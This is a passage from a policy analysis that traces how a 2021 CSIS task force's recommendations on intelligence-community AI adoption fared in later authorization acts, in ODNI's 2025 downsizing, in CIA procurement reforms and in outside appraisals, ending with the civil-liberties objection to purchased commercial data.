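Section 7506 of the fiscal 2024 act established the Intelligence Innovation Board, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). So the board existed in law when Haines gave her August 2024 speech on partnerships, but she did not mention it.

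The board's name is the closest match on the list, but the board fails the last test because Himes's subcommittee had recommended one with the same name and much the same purpose. Himes had written in 2020 that his subcommittee would keep pressing for its recommendations, and by 2023 he was the senior Democrat on the full House committee, whose bill that year included the board. The simplest explanation is that the committee carried out its own proposal. CSIS may have helped by repeating the proposal, and may have taken the idea from the House. The timing fits this explanation, since the task force at first doubted new bodies and then proposed this one in its final report, which came out after the House study.

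The House committee's fiscal 2024 bill would also have required a chief technology officer in every agency. R79 had suggested one for the IC as a whole, which would have distributed authority very differently. Congress amended section 6702 that year, adding a further subsection on the DNI's AI policies (*50 U.S.C. § 3334m*).

The Senate committee's fiscal 2025 bill called for better vetting of the board's members for conflicts of interest, and the final act appears to have kept that change. R58 had not addressed such conflicts, though some members of the board it proposed would have something to sell to the agencies. Little else in the fiscal 2025 legislation can be compared with the recommendations. The technology title of the House bill covered the approval of secure facilities, research security, a report on biotechnology, and how long security clearances and polygraph tests take. The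 task force had also worried about these practical obstacles, but that title created none of the institutions the task force had asked for.

### Fiscal 2026 and the Technology Bridge Fund

Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, covers the agencies' chief AI officers, the reuse of AI systems across agencies, and ways to track how well those systems perform. It continues work Congress began in section 6702. Tracking performance after a system is in use partly meets R98, on testing and validation, but this is general good practice, and the idea could have come from many other sources.

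The House had wanted the same act to reform open-source intelligence, but negotiators dropped those reforms from the final text. The task force had failed to agree on where open-source work belonged, and five years later Congress still had not settled the question.

The proposal closest to the investment fund in R80 came from Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, with Mark Warner and two other senators. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Community Technology Bridge Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a fund, run by the DNI, to help companies and non-profits move a product from research to a prototype or into production. The bill authorises $75 million a year and caps the fund's balance at $75 million.

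The Senate bill closely matches R80 in two respects. ODNI would be in charge, and the money would remain available until spent, so a project would not end because a budget year did. But the purposes differ. CSIS wanted to develop new capabilities for the IC, while the bill would help only organisations that already had a research agreement with an intelligence agency, and only if the DNI or an agency head attested that an agency would use the product. The bill would also limit help to small businesses and firms that do not usually work for the Pentagon. The help could be a grant, a purchase or a payment for shares.

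The bill is therefore more a remedy for the "valley of death" than a research fund, and in that respect it is more like the section 6713 pilot. The House study argued for flexible multiyear money before CSIS did, so even the parts of the bill that match R80 did not obviously come from it. It is unclear whether any version of the fund has become law, and even if one has, the fund would have no money without an appropriation.

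### The fiscal 2027 bills

The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would undo some of this. It would repeal the IC Innovation Unit, the only body in law based even loosely on R54, and the post of IC chief data officer. The DNI could still give the officer's work to someone else, but no law would require the DNI to have such an official. The proposals come as ODNI is already losing staff.

The same bill would create a technology fellowship similar to the one in R63. CSIS had proposed that eight to ten intelligence officers a year work in a technology organisation, with the innovation board and In-Q-Tel helping to place them. A fellowship costs little and doesn't need a new office, which may explain why it appeals to senators who are otherwise cutting back. Again, the House study had already made a more general proposal, for talent exchanges, but R63 is more specific about the number of officers and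 the length of placements.

The House bill, by contrast, would put the IC chief AI officer into statute, so a future DNI could not simply leave the post empty or abolish it. It would also require budget figures for open-source intelligence, without which Congress can hardly judge whether open sources have the standing the task force wanted for them. The House Intelligence Committee approved the bill in July 2026 (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*).

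Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress follows its usual practice, it will pass the merged version as part of the defense authorization act. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists floor action on the House version of that act, H.R. 8800; the Senate version is S. 4784. Until the two chambers agree on a text, the Innovation Unit and the chief data officer remain in law, and the fellowship and the statutory AI post are only proposals.

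## What has lasted since 2025, and how have commentators judged it?

The CSIS task force designed its plan around a strong ODNI. It wanted the DNI to launch an innovation initiative, the PDDNI to run it, and Congress to pay for a technology fund under the DNI's control (R44, R45 and R80). In 2025 the Trump administration started making ODNI much smaller.

### ODNI 2.0

Tulsi Gabbard, Haines's successor as DNI, announced a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0" on 20 August 2025. ODNI (2025) promised to shrink by more than 40 per cent by the end of September and to save over $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan puts the cut at "nearly 50%". According to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025), the office had slightly fewer than 2,000 employees when Trump returned to power and about 1,500 by August. Another 200 were about to go, which would bring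 the total cut to about 35 per cent, less than either of ODNI's figures.

The savings are also hard to check because ODNI gave separate figures for only four changes, to its university and three of its centres. These add up to $86 million, about an eighth of the promised total. Salaries and contracts presumably account for most of the rest.

| Part of ODNI | Plan in August 2025 | Field |
|---|---|---|
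| External Research Council | Abolish | Outside research for the National Intelligence Council |
| Strategic Futures Group | Abolish | Long-range forecasting |
| Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Move core functions elsewhere in ODNI | Cyber threats |
| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | Move core functions elsewhere in ODNI | Weapons and biological threats |
| National Intelligence University | Transfer its intelligence programmes to the National Defense University | Training |
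| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | Keep, but turn to near-term problems | Research |
| Chief AI officer, chief data officer, OSINT executive | No mention | AI, data and open sources |

The last row means only that ODNI did not announce the closure of these posts. They may have lost staff or stood empty.

The External Research Council, the part of Haines's 2024 plans closest to the innovation board in R58, lasted less than a year. ODNI said it closed the council because its members were political appointees who brought their own biases into intelligence work.

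IARPA, which task force member Jason Matheny once led, survived, but Gabbard told it to fix present gaps instead of investing in long-term ideas that might never prove useful. The task force also wanted quick results from existing tools, but it had designed the R80 fund partly for "leap-ahead" fields, which take years to become useful.

Gabbard was closer to the task force's position on procurement. She had issued guidance to speed up essential purchases and make more use of commercial technology, and she promised a simpler contracting route for companies working on emerging technologies. But that route was for companies the IC had already approved. It would do little for a start-up seeking its first intelligence contract, the kind of firm the ICWERX hub in R54 was supposed to reach.

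The administration justified the cuts by arguing that ODNI had grown well beyond its coordinating role and was duplicating others' work. The National Intelligence Council, for example, already followed cyber threats and weapons proliferation. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Gabbard's plan, having proposed in June 2025 to cap ODNI's full-time staff at 650. A small office could still carry out some of the task force's ideas, since naming a lead official or agreeing on a data standard requires authority more than staff.

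Sue Gordon, PDDNI from 2017 to 2019, was more critical. In *What Gabbard's ODNI cuts mean for U.S. intelligence agencies*, Nawaz and Sagalyn present her PBS interview, in which she found some of the plan good, some bad and some dangerous. She agreed that a staff organisation should review itself after 20 years, but thought it bad that nobody had defined what the smaller ODNI was for. In her time, she said, ODNI had tried to lead through the budget so that it could invest in AI across the agencies. She thought it dangerous to base the cuts on the claim that the IC had become corrupt or politicised, which did not match her 30 years of experience. Gordon was not on the task force, but she had a stake in the argument because she had held the job that R45 would put in charge of innovation, and ODNI published its AIM strategy while she was there.

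Her question about purpose matters most for the task force's plan, because a board, a fund and a technology unit all need people to run them. The IC Innovation Unit that Congress authorised in 2023 could have up to 50 staff. That would be one employee in thirteen in an office of 650, and a director ordered to shrink the office has little reason to ask Congress to fund the unit.

### AI leadership in 2026

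In July 2026, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job of IC chief AI officer, who leads AI policy across the IC. Haines had created the post without a statute, and the House Intelligence Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would put it into law. The committee said the bill would also "significantly" increase funding for agencies to use frontier models, the most capable AI systems, but the unclassified text gives no amount. Agencies can keep buying AI without a coordinator, but they are more likely to buy incompatible systems or pay twice for the same work.

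The CIA was changing faster, or at least more publicly. On 9 February 2026, it announced a new framework for buying commercial technology (CIA, 2026). Under it, the agency aims to complete most commercial technology purchases within six months. One of the unnamed firms in the task force's report had waited ten months just to get on contract. In a speech on 30 June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency had made nearly 400 purchases in the framework's first months (FedScoop, *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*). That figure is Ratcliffe's own count, and it does not show how many of the products officers now use.

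The CIA also opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies, and turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems focused on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Open-source intelligence work moved out of the directorate. The task force's members had agreed that the open-source centre was in the wrong place, but had not agreed on where it should go. FedScoop reported where the directorate's offensive cyber work went, but not where the open-source work went.

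Ratcliffe promised to standardise data across the CIA. This is R90's aim on a smaller scale. The difference matters because 18 agencies could each standardise their own data and still label the same object in 18 different ways.

Ratcliffe also said the CIA would "take smart risks" with AI, experiment and correct course as it went. The task force had written in the executive summary of its 2021 report that the IC's culture must "take and reward calculated risks". The idea is the same, but technology executives and reform-minded officials have voiced it for decades, so Ratcliffe could have picked it up almost anywhere. FedScoop's account of the speech does not mention the task force. He was speaking at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, a longtime CIA supplier that had also briefed the task force.

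Jay Clayton, who was DNI by the autumn of 2026, took on a large AI role of a different kind. On 5 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) described him in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* as chairman of the administration's AI task force (unrelated to the CSIS one), which was trying to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton had so far received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

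That job concerns how the government treats AI companies, whereas the CSIS task force wanted the DNI to work on how intelligence officers use AI, through training, shared data, testing and procurement. Clayton's standing at the White House might help him get money or attention for that work, but it might equally leave him less time for it. He also now has to press for good behaviour from companies whose products his agencies want to buy.

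### Appraisals that name the report

There seem to be few published appraisals of *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, and most of the favourable ones come from people with some connection to it. This makes its influence harder to judge, because a debate among outsiders over the 103 recommendations would have left a public record of which ones officials accepted or rejected, and why.

The fullest appraisal of the CSIS report is *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022), a study by the National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science. ODNI paid for the study. Its committee "generally concurs with the major findings" of the CSIS report. Both groups wanted a senior technology chief, and CSIS proposed a chief technology officer (R79). The committee also covered fields other than AI, such as biology, chemistry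 and materials, and looked outside the agencies to universities, companies and foreign research.

Frederick Chang, the committee's chairman, wrote in the preface that Covid restrictions had made the study shallower and "more generic" than the committee intended. He added that because CSIS had already published a detailed study, the National Academies treated theirs partly as a supplement to it. This documents the task force's influence, though only on another group of advisers. The task force did not prompt the National Academies study, which was under discussion before the pandemic, when the task force did not yet exist.

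The committee did gather its own evidence, through two workshops and interviews with the agencies' science and technology managers. Like the task force, it found a closed, risk-averse culture and slow contracting. It also described ODNI's director of science and technology as "more coordinator than leader", without the resources to understand what all the agencies needed. Managers complained that the IC's joint science committee looked only superficially at each agency's work, although some thought it was improving. The committee also warned that the agencies' own research programmes favour short-term needs and that the IC as a whole needed a longer-term view, which makes Gabbard's later orders to IARPA look riskier.

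The study was not wholly independent of the task force. Robert Hale of CSIS and Anthony Vinci of CNAS sat on the study committee. Haines was on the CNAS board in 2020 and was running ODNI when the study came out. Robert Cardillo, one of the task force's commissioners, belonged to the National Academies' board on intelligence studies.

The Cipher Brief's *How Does the Intelligence Community Adapt in the Age of AI?*, a 2023 opinion piece, calls the CSIS work "a remarkable report" and repeats its finding that culture was blocking progress. Its author was a senior adviser to Palantir, which had briefed the task force and sells data software to intelligence agencies. The author's own proposal is that the IC begin with a large AI project to declassify documents and use what it learns on harder problems.

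The other favourable comments come from participants. The Intelligence Studies Project, whose director Stephen Slick was a commissioner, presented the recommendations as material for the incoming administration and the congressional committees. Booz Allen, the sponsor, also promoted them.

Haines praised CSIS in general terms at one of its events in April 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *Global Security Forum 2024* (2024), she said she could not express "how much we rely on the expertise, on the papers" produced there. Emily Harding, who runs CSIS's intelligence programme and used to work for Haines, had just introduced her. Haines was thanking her hosts for everything CSIS publishes, so her remarks do not show that she used the task force's work.

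Brian Katz, who wrote the report, might have carried its ideas into government himself. According to his CSIS staff biography, *Brian Katz*, he advised the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security in 2021 and 2022, and its under secretary for research and engineering in 2023. He worked on defence and intelligence technology policy, so he had a better opportunity to promote the recommendations than most former members of the task force. But many of the most important recommendations were for ODNI, not the Pentagon.

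### Later calls for the same changes

Much more commentary shares the task force's goals without discussing its report. The most active group is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit led by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had also chaired NSCAI. In *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024), SCSP urged the agencies to rapidly expand their use of generative AI, build new partnerships at home and abroad, and use more open and commercial data.

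SCSP has close ties to the task force and to Haines. Three senior advisers on its 2024 report (Cardillo, Michael Allen and Amy Zegart) had been commissioners on the task force, and Michèle Flournoy, who wrote about AI testing with Haines, was one of SCSP's leaders.

In January 2025 the group sent the incoming Trump administration a memo, Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*. It warned that US agencies were "already falling behind" on AI and losing ground to China, Israel and others, and it named "self-imposed red tape" as the biggest obstacle to faster use. Several of its proposals would have been familiar to anyone who had read the CSIS report:

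- The open-source centre would move from the CIA to the DNI, with at least 100 more staff. The task force had considered a home in ODNI but recommended only a study (R25).
- A council of experts from industry and academia would advise agency leaders on technology, much like the board in R58.
- A new office would attract private money to help companies with proven products through the "valley of death" between prototype and purchase. R80 had proposed a public fund with a wider purpose.
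- Foreign technology would rise in the list of intelligence priorities, as in R5.

The wording is also similar. The CSIS executive summary opens with a new era of transformation "unprecedented in its history", and its next sentence begins "Driven by artificial intelligence (AI) and associated emerging technologies". The memo uses both phrases in the same order. Later, both texts use "Through all of this" to introduce the point that the core mission has not changed. SCSP gives no source for these lines. This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the simplest explanation is that whoever drafted the memo had the CSIS text or something based on it.

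This is some of the best evidence that the task force's work stayed in use, since its language reached a second administration four years later under another group's name. It does not show that the new administration took the advice. SCSP wanted to add a large open-source centre to ODNI, but seven months later Gabbard announced that ODNI would shrink.

The task force warned of "eventual obsolescence" in 2021, and people inside the profession were still giving similar warnings in 2026. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article by Schlickenmaier for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, warned that without change the IC risked becoming obsolete before it knew it. Schlickenmaier is a former senior CIA analyst with no evident tie to the task force.

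### A ready agenda or a familiar one?

Supporters of the report can say that it gave incoming officials an agenda they could use at once. Its executive summary lists eight main steps for the new DNI and agency leaders, most with numbered recommendations attached. The timing was also good. Usher and colleagues list four things that have historically driven change in the IC: an intelligence failure, a foreign policy crisis, pressure from Congress, and new leaders. The task force had new leaders to appeal to and had been talking to the staff of both intelligence committees. However, Haines never publicly adopted the eight steps as a programme, and the two most distinctive ones, the initiative and the board, do not appear to have started at ODNI under her.

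A sceptic would say that the report mostly repeated what everyone in the field already believed. No commentator seems to have published this criticism of the task force by name, but CSIS itself wrote that almost all the agencies, their leaders and interested outsiders already recognised the problem. The Palantir adviser who admired the report also wrote in The Cipher Brief that "study after study" had warned of the IC's declining share of technical knowledge.

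The sceptic also complains that little changed afterwards. The task force blamed an aversion to risk in 2021, the National Academies found the same thing in 2022, and SCSP was still complaining about red tape in 2025. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution*, a 2026 opinion piece by a former federal official, welcomes the CIA's new buying rules but sees a familiar pattern of bold announcements followed by hard work against "entrenched processes". The article does not mention the task force, and it is not known whether its author has ties to CSIS or Haines.

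These complaints are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They rest on interviews and experience, and none compares how long purchases took in 2021 and 2025. They also aren't independent of one another, since Cardillo, for one, had a role at the task force, the National Academies and SCSP. Some of the authors also work with companies that would gain from faster buying.

In 2021 the CIA under William Burns announced a new post of chief technology officer and a mission centre for technology and transnational threats. It rewrote its buying rules in 2026, so the sceptic is probably wrong that procurement has not changed, at least at the CIA. None of the accounts of these changes attributes them to the task force. The report's defenders can fairly reply that somebody still needs to write a consensus down in detail, and the National Academies used the report as such a record.

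### The objection to purchased data

The civil-liberties objection applies to everyone who wants the agencies to use more commercial data, including the task force and SCSP. Senator Ron Wyden, its most prominent proponent, argues that agencies should not be able to buy information about Americans that they would otherwise need a court order to get. Wyden was not part of the task force, though he served on the Senate committee whose staff had helped it. The outside advisers who reported to Haines in 2022 shared some of his concern about privacy but thought the data had intelligence value.

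AI and data sharing make this worry more serious. A set of phone locations threatens privacy more when 18 agencies can search it alongside all their other data than when one agency buys it for one purpose. The Special Competitive Studies Project recommended something close to this kind of sharing. Agencies would have to buy open-source data through a single centre, which would make it available across the IC through AI tools.

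SCSP argued in reply that private companies and foreign rivals already exploit such data, and that central buying would stop agencies from paying twice. This does not address Wyden's objection to the lack of a warrant, and the memo's proposals on open sources include no privacy rules. The task force did better by devoting a recommendation to the problem (R100), and ODNI's 2024 framework later set rules for the most sensitive purchases.

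Those rules depend on ODNI having the staff and the will to check that agencies follow them. In its 2025 plan, ODNI invoked civil liberties only against the Foreign Malign Influence Center, for its dealings with social media companies. The plan did not mention purchased data.
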